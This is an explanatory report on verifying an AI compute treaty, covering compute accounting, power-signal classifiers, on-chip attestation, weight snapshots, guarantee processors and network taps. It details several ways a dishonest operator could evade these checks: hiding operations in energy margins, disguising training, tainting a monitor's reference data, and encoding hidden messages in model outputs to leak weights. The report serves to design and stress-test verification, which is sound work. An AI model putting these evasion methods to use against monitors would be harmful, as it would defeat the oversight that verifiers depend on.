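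Nuclear inspectors have long worked with accounts that don't quite balance. A plant handling plutonium starts with its recorded stock, adds what it received, subtracts what it shipped, and compares the result with a measured inventory. Inspectors call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because measurements have errors and material collects in pipes, so inspectors check whether it is larger than these causes can explain.

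In some doubtful cases, the International Atomic Energy Agency has the plant re-establish its inventory, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues cite this remedy as a model for investigating AI sites. Compute verifiers can only partly do the same, because they can recount the chips but must rely on records for past chip-hours. The main source of error also differs. Many of a scale's random errors cancel out over repeated weighings, but an MFU assumption that is ten percentage points too high is wrong in the same direction every day. The prover also knows its true MFU and can exploit the verifier's mistake.

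The verifier should therefore investigate a large residual before alleging a violation. Baker and colleagues would begin with a request for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts from both sides. If doubts remained, the verifier could test more samples or ask to see more of the code than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the site shut down during the investigation, at a high economic cost. They also consider partial penalties for ambiguous findings, since a state might otherwise commit a large violation through many small ones that each look innocent. Such a penalty would sometimes fall on an operator that had done nothing wrong except run slow software.

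### How large a residual would governments accept?

Better measurement can shrink the residual, but governments have to decide how much of it they can tolerate. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, compares this decision with the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would need on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. In Daley's account, each number reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than a scientific calculation, and every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

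For AI, Daley has in mind a case very close to the example rule, in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation. The two countries would have to agree on the smallest hidden run the system must detect, how soon and with what probability it must do so, and how to add up the computation of a run spread over several sites.

Officials can draw different conclusions from the same records if they assume different limits on MFU. For the honest operator at 40% MFU, an official who believes that nobody could do better than 45% calculates that the site could have hidden a run of 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and approves the site. A sceptic who insists that 60% is possible calculates 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and says the site may have broken the treaty. During the test-ban debates, opponents argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off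 in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but, as Daley recounts, its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions, and opponents chose the ones most favourable to a cheat. Opponents of an AI treaty could similarly choose to assume a high MFU.

More information would narrow the disagreement, but Daley argues that each step to increase assurance may also expose strategic secrets. In his account, the inspected state then restricts access, which leaves the other side less certain, and domestic opponents of the treaty use that uncertainty to demand more access. He draws on the history of arms control and does not measure how much any particular AI monitoring system would reveal.

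Under compute accounting, an operator that claims 40% utilization would have to show that the figure is true by explaining where the rest of its capacity went. Records of failed chips would help, but Daley points out that patterns of outages can reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Details of the training software would help even more, but they are trade secrets.

The exposure would be reduced if only a computer that both sides trust could read these records, and it released only a verdict. Daley wants monitoring designed this way so that the inspected state can check exactly what information leaves the site. He considers the approach unproven for large AI clusters against a determined government. No design could stop that government from combining the verdicts with satellite images and other intelligence.

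## Estimating computation from power and other physical signals

The two remaining accounting options from Baker and colleagues use sensors instead of assuming an efficiency. Option B estimates executed operations from energy use, and Option C compares the chips' physical signals with the declared work.

### From energy to operations

Every operation uses energy. A verifier that knew how many operations the chips performed per joule could therefore calculate the total from a power meter:

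operations executed = ∫ P(t) × R(t) dt

P is the power in watts at each moment, R is the efficiency in operations per joule, and the integral adds up their product over the monitoring period. Baker and colleagues write the efficiency as "OP per Watt", but a watt is one joule per second, so the units balance only with operations per joule.

The example site draws about 10 megawatts, or 7.8 × 10^13 joules over 90 days. Suppose the honest operator that declared 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% MFU repeats some calculations to save memory, so that its HFU is 45%. Its chips then execute 3.5 × 10^25 operations, about 4.5 × 10^11 per joule. If the verifier's figure for operations per joule is 10% too high, it overestimates the total by 3.5 × 10^24, about a third of the treaty threshold. Even with an exact total, 3.9 × 10^24 operations would be unexplained if the verifier did not allow for the repeated calculations.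 With both errors, the unexplained amount would be 7.4 × 10^24, enough to cause a false alarm if the alarm were set at half the threshold.

### Why the conversion varies

Estimating computation from power to within 10% would be hard because the energy used per operation varies with the workload. Kimpson and colleagues measured this energy on an Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100, using matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, input values and memory location. It ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, a 25-fold difference.

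| What the prover can change | Why it affects energy | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Longer numbers need more circuitry | 13.5-fold between 32-bit and 8-bit |
| Values in the calculation | Transistors use energy when they switch, and zeros switch few of them | 1.9-fold |
| Location of the data | Fetching from more distant memory activates more circuits | 1.04-fold in this test |
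| Voltage | Energy rises with the square of the voltage | About 1.5-fold, an estimate from device physics |

Memory traffic made little difference here because a large matrix multiplication reuses each number many times. Accessing a chip's main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as accessing its on-chip memory, so the effect should be much larger for work limited by memory speed, such as generating text. A faster clock increases operations per second and power in proportion, but it also needs a higher voltage, which increases the energy used per operation.

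Some of the power goes to leakage current in transistors and to fans and pumps rather than to arithmetic. The A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts when idle, depending on what it had just been doing. Throughput also depends on cooling, because a better-cooled chip can sustain a higher clock speed. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day during Llama 3 training.

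### One reading, several explanations

The same meter reading can mean many cheap operations or fewer expensive ones. A dishonest prover can therefore run its declared work in the cheapest way, let the verifier assume an expensive way, and spend the difference on secret work. Kimpson and colleagues derived a limit on how much energy alone would let it hide:

hidden operations ≤ [(e_high − e_low) × declared operations + overhead range] ÷ e_hidden

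Here e_high and e_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and e_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The overhead range is the uncertainty in how much energy is used for anything other than arithmetic. The hidden work must also fit into the chip time that the declared work leaves free.

For an A100 whose declared work is confirmed as 16-bit, the limit on hidden work peaks at 1.16 times what the chip could do over the period at its 16-bit peak rate. It can exceed 1 because hidden work could use 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak rate. If the hidden work also had to be 16-bit, as large-scale training probably would be, the limit would fall to 0.66. Actual schedules may never reach these worst cases, so the researchers also tried the deception themselves. They did the same declared work as an honest run, but on input values that take less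 energy to process, and added secret 8-bit operations until the energy use matched. The declared work took up 22% of the chip's capacity, and the secret operations equalled another 41%. If the whole example site behaved like that one chip, 41% would be 3.2 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold.

The limit of 1.16 is also pessimistic because it assumes that hidden operations use only as much energy as multiplying zeros, which would train nothing. When Kimpson and colleagues instead used the energy needed to run layers of a real language model, and assumed that the verifier could also re-run the declared work, observe the clock and narrow down the idle power, the limit fell to 0.059. At the example site, that would be 4.6 × 10^24 operations, just below the alarm at half the threshold. But this result depends on observing the clock, and they know of no way for a verifier to do this today.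 Without clock observations, the limit stays near 1 even if the verifier re-runs the declared work.

Baker and colleagues suggest giving the prover a "menu of options" for each reading, with one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was answering queries. The prover would then account for one of them. They also found a way to cheat. Suppose one server could have done 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, while a second could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. The prover claims the first did 100 of A and the second did 100 of B, when the first really did 200 of B and the second 200 of A. This leaves 100 operations of each job undeclared. To prevent this, the verifier would accept only combinations that use the servers about as efficiently as possible.

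Power readings are more useful for checking whether chips were busy at all. A fully loaded A100 draws about 370 watts, far more than an idle one, so a meter can expose a false claim that chips were idle. It would not show which model the chips were running.

### Recognizing training by its power pattern

The pattern of power use over time contains information that the total does not. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power. Several experiments reported such rates later that year.

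Training produces a regular pattern in power use that inference lacks. Power use drops briefly at the end of each training step because updating the weights mostly involves moving data through memory.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for signs of hidden training in the chips' own activity counters. Their data covered 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, 40 inference workloads, and 19 workloads unrelated to machine learning. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, report that accuracy averaged 98.2% across twenty kinds of disguise but was only 42.6% on the hardest. The counters have a more basic weakness as evidence against a state, because the operator controls the software that reads them and could replay readings from an innocent job.

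Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 instead of relying on the counters. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and fitted a classifier to sort the recordings into training, inference and other work. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in the data used to fit it.

Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded another 680 traces using four ways to disguise training, as a dishonest operator might. They tested the classifier on each disguise after fitting it to the other three, and it caught at least 99% of the training under three of them. It caught only 48–88% under the fourth, which mixed ordinary inference with short bursts of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Adding a check for the drop in power raised this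 to at least 98%, but they designed the check for this disguise, and it may not work as well on others. The disguises cut training speed by 28–69%. LoRA also limits what an operator can change in a model, so it is probably poorly suited to the huge runs that the example rule covers.

A classifier can also fail on honest work that its makers did not include. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers to new recordings from an H200. One mistook all the prompt reading (the stage of inference in which a model processes a user's question) for training. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

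### Matching the pattern to the declaration

Kimpson's method is close to Option C. A program learns the patterns in the electrical current during declared work and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of hidden training. The declared work was inference with a small model of 168 million parameters, plus idle time. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows containing hidden training, under five kinds of disguise. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

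One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. But if every chip at the example site had its own monitor and raised false alarms that often, inspectors would face about 27,000 a day. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms on many chips at once, which a run big enough to break the rule would probably cause.

The method also needs reference recordings that contain only declared work, but the operator controls the chips while the verifier records them. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level. The monitor then missed the entire hidden run that most resembled declared work, and it raised no extra alarms that would have revealed the fault. The verifier would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training that is hard to recognize. It would also need recordings from several days,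 because a monitor using a reference made in about four minutes wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Non-AI programs also set it off, as did training runs that discarded every update. A lack of alarms is also ambiguous, because an operator could presumably train a secret model of the same design as its declared one, on different data, with almost the same power pattern. Baker and colleagues worry that an operator might also compress declared work into fewer chip-hours while preserving its pattern. Scher and Thiergart, who assume that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat, expect classification by power alone to be difficult. They think temporary access to the code would help, because the verifier could then collect correctly labelled examples from the chips it has to monitor.

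### Listening to a whole site

The experiments by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson each used a single chip. In a large cluster, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the whole site's power use rises and falls with it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on the site's power supply could detect this pattern. They used simulated measurements because they had none from a real site.

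Their program follows the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Of eight disguises, only varying the amount of work in each training step hid many runs. The most effective version hid 73% of five-minute windows, but a test that combined a full day of readings still caught 87% of the runs.

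In a trial with a small model, that version needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. If this held for large models, an operator at the example site would need 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP to match a model trained at the threshold, and a run that large would be much harder to hide in the compute accounts.

These results apply to a site that has declared only inference. The example site has declared a large training run, so the verifier would expect the rhythm and would have to determine whether there was a second run and how large it was. Kimpson and colleagues say this would require the total-energy method, which has wide margins. Innocent work can also have a regular cycle, such as when a company processes a large batch of documents overnight.

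### Where to put the meters and how to seal them

| Position | Precision | Cost | Tamper protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Lowest: includes cooling, networking and ordinary processors | A few standard meters | Few devices to seal, but inspectors must look for other power sources |
| Rack or server | Medium: includes the other equipment in the rack | About 1,250 meters at the example site, with one per server and eight chips in each | Seals and cameras throughout the building |
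| Chip | Highest: little except the chip itself | 10,000 sensors, and possibly redesigned servers | Seals inside or around every server |

Baker and colleagues expect that measuring each chip's total energy precisely might require manufacturers to redesign servers so that a device sits between each chip and its power supply. A clamp-on probe is simpler, but the type used on the H200 does not register steady current and misses the power that reaches the chip through its slot on the circuit board. This makes it unsuitable for adding up energy in Option B, though it is suited to recognizing patterns in Option C.

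Even a perfectly sealed meter can't measure power that reaches the chips by another route. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and check the meter's readings against the site's cooling equipment and heat output. A large enough battery could also charge and discharge in time with the training steps, so that a meter on the building's supply recorded a steady load. Kimpson and colleagues would place a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, since its charging would follow the same rhythm. If the operator put batteries inside the racks, the verifier would need meters there too.

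The prover also has reason to fear the sensors because, as Gargiulo and Kulp note, other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure of models and even their weights. Baker and colleagues would keep the meters' records on site, where inspectors could read them under the owner's supervision, and let the owner take apart a random sample of meters to look for unauthorized functions. The verifier could also offer to use slower sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did almost as well with 256 times fewer readings per second, though they did not test whether this would protect the model.

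## Meters and attestation built into AI chips

Counters inside a chip can measure its work more directly than an external power meter can. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and data sent to other chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. An exact count would remove much of the guesswork from compute accounting, although the operator would still have to explain any calculations it repeated to save memory.

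However, the operator controls the software that reads these counters, so most proposals for on-chip monitoring aim to produce a record that the chip's owner cannot falsify.

### What enters the record and who signs it

| Mechanism | What enters the record | Who signs it | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation counters | Operations, memory accesses, data traffic | Nobody | How busy the chip was, if the operator is honest |
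| Signed usage log | The same readings | The chip | Which chip the readings came from |
| Secure boot with attestation | The version of the chip's built-in software | The manufacturer signs the software, and the chip signs the report | Whether the chip started with approved software |
| Confidential computing | The programs, and in some designs the data, that the chip loaded | The main processor and the AI chip | What ran in the protected part of the machine |

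*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signatures use pairs of keys. A security module in the chip creates a private key, which never leaves the chip, and a public key, which the verifier receives before monitoring starts. The chip signs each reading with the private key, and the verifier checks the signature with the public one. A valid signature shows that the reading came from a device holding the private key, but the counter could still be wrong, and an owner who managed to extract the key could sign any number.

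Designers also have to choose what to count. Clock cycles are relatively easy to count and hard to falsify, but they show little more than how long the chip was active. So the verifier would still have to assume an MFU.

Secure boot protects the firmware, the low-level software that would do the counting. When the chip starts, it runs the firmware only if it finds a valid signature from the manufacturer. A related feature, rollback protection, stops the owner from reinstalling an older signed version that kept no log. Attackers have beaten secure boot on some devices by disturbing the voltage at the moment of the check, so that the chip accepts unsigned firmware.

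Confidential computing extends this protection to the programs that run on the machine. Cloud customers use it to keep their data secret from the provider. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have been adapting it to document how a developer trained a model. An auditor receives the code and data along with signatures from the hardware that loaded them. This is good evidence about declared work, but the operator can still run other software outside the protected environment. To show that nothing else ran, the operator would need a signed record for every chip, covering every hour.

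### What current chips offer

The H100 has several of the necessary parts. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip during manufacture, and the chip supports secure boot and signed attestation reports. In April 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Petrie and Aarne, noted that Nvidia's early-access version of confidential computing covered one server at a time. A training run at the treaty threshold would occupy hundreds of servers. Nvidia also did not claim that confidential computing would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

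The next generation of Nvidia chips, Blackwell, has expanded security and attestation features, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The company was also developing optional software that would report on the health and integrity of a customer's chips and estimate their location.

Nvidia's monitoring software already reveals more than some chip owners intend. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 export-controlled chips from the readings of an Nvidia tool called DCGM Exporter. Data centers use the tool to monitor server performance, but outsiders can often reach it, sometimes without a password. A treaty verifier could not rely on this access, since a state with something to hide would block it.

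The existing counters could be enough for governments to regulate cooperative domestic companies. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as the cheapest form of on-chip metering and the weakest against a determined cheat, because Nvidia designed them for debugging.

### Snapshots of the model

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an approach on which later work has drawn. (Chinchilla was a language model of 2022.) Instead of counting operations, each chip would keep occasional evidence of the model it was training:

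1. At random moments, on average once every ten days, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. In a large run, each chip holds only part of the model.
2. The firmware computes a hash, a short digest that would change if anyone altered the copy. It stores the hash in protected memory on the chip or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
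3. The prover keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in the order the model read them, and copies of the whole model from various stages. It gives the verifier hashes of the transcript.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. The prover loads the transcript onto a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both parties have inspected. The cluster repeats parts of the training to check that the transcript really leads to the snapshot.

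Snapshots have to be taken at random times, because a prover who knew when the next one was due could swap in weights from a compliant model. A snapshot is useful evidence because it contains millions or billions of numbers, so two different training runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same one. But it does not show how large a run it came from, so the prover would need a transcript for every run on the sampled chips, including small experiments.

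The pauses could waste a lot of computing time. The example site would take about 1,000 snapshots a day. If all 10,000 chips worked in step on a single model, the whole run would have to stop for each one, about every minute and a half.

### Why inspectors need only a few chips

A large run leaves snapshots on many chips, and inspectors need to find only one. At peak speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP spread over 90 days would need at least 1,286 of the example site's 10,000 chips, or 13%. Inspecting 17 randomly chosen chips would give about a 90% chance of finding the run, since the chance that all 17 miss it is about 0.87^17, or 10%.

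That is close to the worst case for the inspectors. At a more realistic 40% of peak, the run would need about 3,200 chips, and six samples would be enough. If the prover instead used every chip at peak and finished in 12 days, about 69% of the chips would have taken a snapshot during the run, and two samples would be enough.

Shavit's general formula is

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × T_m ÷ T, where q = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)).

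Here s is the number of chips to sample in each inspection period of T_m days, and p is the chance of detection the verifier wants. H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days, C is the number of chips the prover owns, and f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day. The first part of q is the smallest share of the prover's chips that could complete the run. The second part is the chance that a chip took at least one snapshot during the inspection period.

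A snapshot from early in a run is not incriminating, because the prover could have stopped before reaching the limit. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least 2H. To catch every run that reaches 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would set H at 5 × 10^24 and sample about 35 chips at the example site instead of 17.

Shavit calculated how many H100-class chips inspectors would need to examine each year for a 90% chance of detecting a year-long run within 30 days of its end:

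| Size of run, H (FLOP) | Prover owns 100,000 chips | Prover owns 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Sampling works better than compute accounting for large fleets. Accounting cannot enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP on a million chips, because no verifier could know their average MFU precisely enough. Sampling the same fleet would take about 7,700 inspections a year by Shavit's formula, which is a lot of work but does not require knowing the MFU.

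Shavit estimated that a future world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would require 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The stock of chips has since grown. An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that approved countries alone had tens of millions of the company's processors in service, though that figure may include models unsuited to large training runs.

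These numbers depend on the verifier being able to tell a true transcript from a forged one, which is the least certain part of the scheme. The transcript check builds on an earlier method for proving who trained a model, and researchers have found ways to fool that method. A state has advantages over an outside forger, since it knows the true history of the run and can use a great deal of computing to produce a false one.

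Shavit suggests making forgery harder by having the prover submit hashes of its settings and data before training starts, when it cannot know which weights the chips will record. This is difficult when the model generates its own training data during training. Shavit would also require every run to start from weights produced by a known random-number generator. The prover could not then report one long run as several short ones, because the later parts would start from already-trained weights.

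AI chips also run climate models and other programs that have no weights to record, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for the firmware to detect them. Some chips would have to be exempt, at least at first, so the result would cover only the chips that the prover had agreed to have monitored.

### Guarantee processors

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would add a small separate computer, which Petrie and Aarne call a guarantee processor, to monitor the AI chip. Both would sit in a secure enclosure, a casing that shows or reacts to tampering. In the design they describe most fully, everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through an interlock, which the guarantee processor can read. The verifier then needs to know much less about the chip's internal design. The guarantee processor could also repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations to check that the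 chip did what its owner declared.

To measure a training run, the guarantee processors have to add up operations across thousands of chips without counting any twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each message carried only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

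Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each chip. Every message carries the sender's full list of chips and their operation counts. The receiver adds any chips missing from its own list and keeps the higher count for any chip on both lists. Chip A then records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list covering all 10,000 chips at the example site would take only about 0.3 megabytes.

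The total is the largest number of operations that could have contributed to a result, however the operator labels the work. If an operator declared two unrelated runs of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each while their chips were exchanging data, the lists would show a total of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The interlocks also encrypt the data between chips, so the operator cannot remove the list from a message in transit.

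An operator could still try to split a run over time by saving the half-trained model, restarting the chips with their counters at zero, and loading the model again as if it were ordinary training data. FlexHEG therefore restricts data from outside the cluster. Either an auditor confirms where the data came from, or the operator has to register a hash of it and wait before using it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with, for example, a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 FLOP through repeated restarts would take at least 30 months. Small amounts of unverified data could enter immediately, but the system would keep a running total.

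The weak point is that a few compromised chips could connect two clusters that are supposed to be separate, passing training updates between them without the lists. O'Gara and colleagues describe this as an attack on cluster-size limits, and it would presumably work against shared operation counts too. If the operator tampered with ten chips at the example site, a random inspection of 35 chips would have only about a 3% chance of including one. Random inspection works well in Shavit's scheme because the prover would have to tamper with nearly every chip in the run.

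The enclosure has to make it difficult to tamper with even a small number of chips. One type has a fine mesh of wires in its walls and measures their electrical properties, which change if someone cuts through. It can then erase the secret keys or destroy the chip with a surge of voltage. But an AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let heat out without giving an attacker a way in. A larger enclosure around many chips would be quicker to design, but the operator could not open it to replace a failed chip without raising suspicion.

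Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at an unknown cost per device. They consider visible evidence of tampering sufficient for verification, because a state that broke into many enclosures would probably get caught. This argument is weaker for shared counts, because the bridging attack requires breaking into only a few enclosures.

### How close these mechanisms are

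Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and placed each in one or more of four categories: deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. On-chip operation counting, attestation of AI workloads, proofs of training such as Shavit's, and FlexHEG all fell into the research and development category, meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. Basic remote attestation is near-term because it can use existing commercial features, but a version that could resist attacks by a state also needs more research.

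A treaty would depend largely on these mechanisms. Ansari names six mechanisms as the core of a treaty system, and four of them, including hardware off-switches, still require research. The other two are physical inspection, which is possible now, and controls on the chip supply chain, which are partly in place. These ratings are one author's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private.

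New hardware would also take years to spread. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years before chips with built-in guarantee processors displace older ones in leading AI development. They think it would be faster to replace the network card that connects each server to the rest of the cluster, because another company could supply the new card without a redesign of the AI chip.

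O’Gara and colleagues drew on a workshop held in August 2024 with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Several of the questions they left open bear directly on undeclared use:

- Which measurements best show how much AI computation a chip has done, without slowing it down?
- How can those measurements withstand an operator that deliberately manipulates its workload?
- What would it take to extend attestation to training runs across many servers?
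- How can a verifier check the training data when only some of the chips receive it?

They also warn about false alarms from enclosures. Even a low rate per chip could repeatedly interrupt a run on thousands of chips.

### Trusting the chip's maker

A signed log is only as reliable as the company that designed the chip, and either party to a treaty may have reason to distrust that company. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20 chip, which it sold to China. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes the regulator's statement, which referred to US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. The regulator also claimed that, according to American experts, Nvidia already had mature technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denies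 that such features could act as backdoors.

The political pressure behind China's suspicion continued in March 2026, when a committee of the US House of Representatives approved a bill to require location checks on advanced AI chips, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). If the Chinese government objects to a location feature, it is very unlikely to accept an American meter that records what its chips compute.

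The opposite problem arises when the state under inspection controls the chipmaker. It could order the company to sign firmware that leaves some operations uncounted. All 10,000 chips at the example site would then produce valid signatures and consistent totals, and inspecting more of them for tampering would not help. Ansari considers this kind of interference a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because one change to a design affects every chip made from it. A power meter might reveal a large discrepancy, but its wide margin of error could hide a smaller one.

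One response is to publish the designs of the parts that do the monitoring. A guarantee processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so both sides could study its plans and compare them with scans of randomly chosen units, while the AI chip's design stays secret. Shavit reported in 2023 that Nvidia, AMD and others had agreed to build Caliptra, an open design for the component that protects a chip's keys and firmware, into their chips. Caliptra covers only that component, and an open design does not guarantee that the factory followed it.

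The two sides could also share control of manufacturing and updates. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitor production of the guarantee processors and publish its own list of their keys, so that others can check the lists against each other. Firmware changes could require approval from several governments. Petrie and Aarne also consider putting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers next to each AI chip and accepting the majority result, although each extra manufacturer would have a chance to sabotage the chip.

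If none of this satisfies both sides, the verifier can put its instruments outside the chip. Cankaya and colleagues designed their data-center traffic monitor so that neither side has to trust a processor the other made. Verification under the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would not rely on chips alone either, and would probably need some combination of on-chip mechanisms, tamper-proof cameras and on-site inspectors.

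### Chips without meters

Even a perfect meter measures only the chip it is built into. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. The more unmetered chips a state might have, the larger a run must be before the system can rule it out. A state with 1,000 unmetered chips as fast as those at the example site could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 290 days at 40% of peak.

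*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds the same limitation in checks on how chips are used for inference. Inference needs relatively few chips, so these checks would give high confidence only if they covered virtually all the relevant clusters. Shavit expected older chips to matter less as faster ones came into use, but each year that new chips are made without meters adds faster unmetered chips to the stock.

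## Network taps and timed memory tests

A state can't build meters into chips it has already installed, but it can let the verifier attach network taps to the cables that connect them. A tap copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, designs a verification system around taps because rival states are unlikely ever to trust the same complex chip. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. In the tap-based system, each side trusts only its own equipment and checks the other side's output.

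### How a tap turns traffic into commitments

Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for the links between a data center and the outside world. All network traffic in or out would pass through it, including customers' requests and the model's answers. Data centers often decrypt incoming traffic just inside the building, and the gateway would sit behind that point, where the data are readable.

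The gateway collects a fixed number of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and calculates a hash of their contents. The verifier receives only the hash, and the operator keeps the data. The hash serves as a commitment, because the verifier would notice if the operator later handed over altered data.

In one example, each packet carries one token and each hash covers 150 packets. If one answer is 120 tokens long and the next is 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the operator would have to produce both answers to account for it. Larger batches mean fewer hashes to store but more computation to repeat at each check. Very small batches could reveal the text to the verifier. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could identify it by hashing all of the about 200,000 tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and looking for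 the match. Hashing 100 packets at a time removes this problem.

The operator may worry that the verifier's processor is sending out secrets along with the hashes it calculates. A passive splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together, gives the operator a copy of everything the processor sends. The operator recalculates the hashes to confirm that the processor sent nothing else. It also runs the hashes through its own device, which evens out their timing so that the processor can't encode information in delays. A second splitter lets the verifier check that this device passed the hashes on unchanged.

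### What an operator could get past the tap

The gateway is meant to stop the operator from getting a hidden job's results out unnoticed, though it can't stop the job from running. An operator might, for example, hide data in the parts of a packet that computers use to manage the connection, so the gateway overwrites those parts with random numbers that both sides generate together. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule.

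The model's answers are much harder to clean of hidden messages. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and small rounding differences mean that repeating the computation may not reproduce every choice. An operator could steer those choices to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this method would carry about 0.1 bits per token even if the verifier re-ran the work. For 200,000 chips at full output, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a terabyte in under three days.

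At the same output per chip, the example site could leak 2 megabits per second if every chip were serving customers. At that rate, sending the weights of a secret model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take about 18 days. It would take 37 days if half the chips were busy with the secret training. Bit-exact re-execution would nearly close this channel.

Operators could also try to send signals out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya and colleagues would use shielding, filters and jamming to keep such signals below about a kilobit per second, since blocking them completely is much harder. Sending the same weights at that rate would take about a century, but a short written answer would take only seconds, so a secret model could be useful to its owner without leaving the data center. The gateway does little to stop questions from reaching the model, because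 Cankaya and colleagues leave the problem of hidden messages in incoming traffic to later work.

They have not built the gateway. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. On their deliberately pessimistic assumption of one token per packet, the example site could send out 32 gigabits per second, about 800 times as much. They expect existing hardware to handle that rate, because other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at 100 gigabits per second. The German stock exchange already uses 60 commercial devices to tap and record traffic on its Frankfurt network. Storage is also affordable. On the same assumption, the example site would have to keep about 31 petabytes of data for the 90 days, which would require roughly €550,000 of hard drives at the price they use.

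### From capture to verdict

Cankaya's overview combines taps with a way to check what they recorded:

1. The tap hashes all traffic continuously, without identifying which packets belong to which job.
2. The operator and the verifier both store the hashes and note when they arrived. The operator also keeps the data and writes a manifest, a list of claims about what each stretch of traffic contained.
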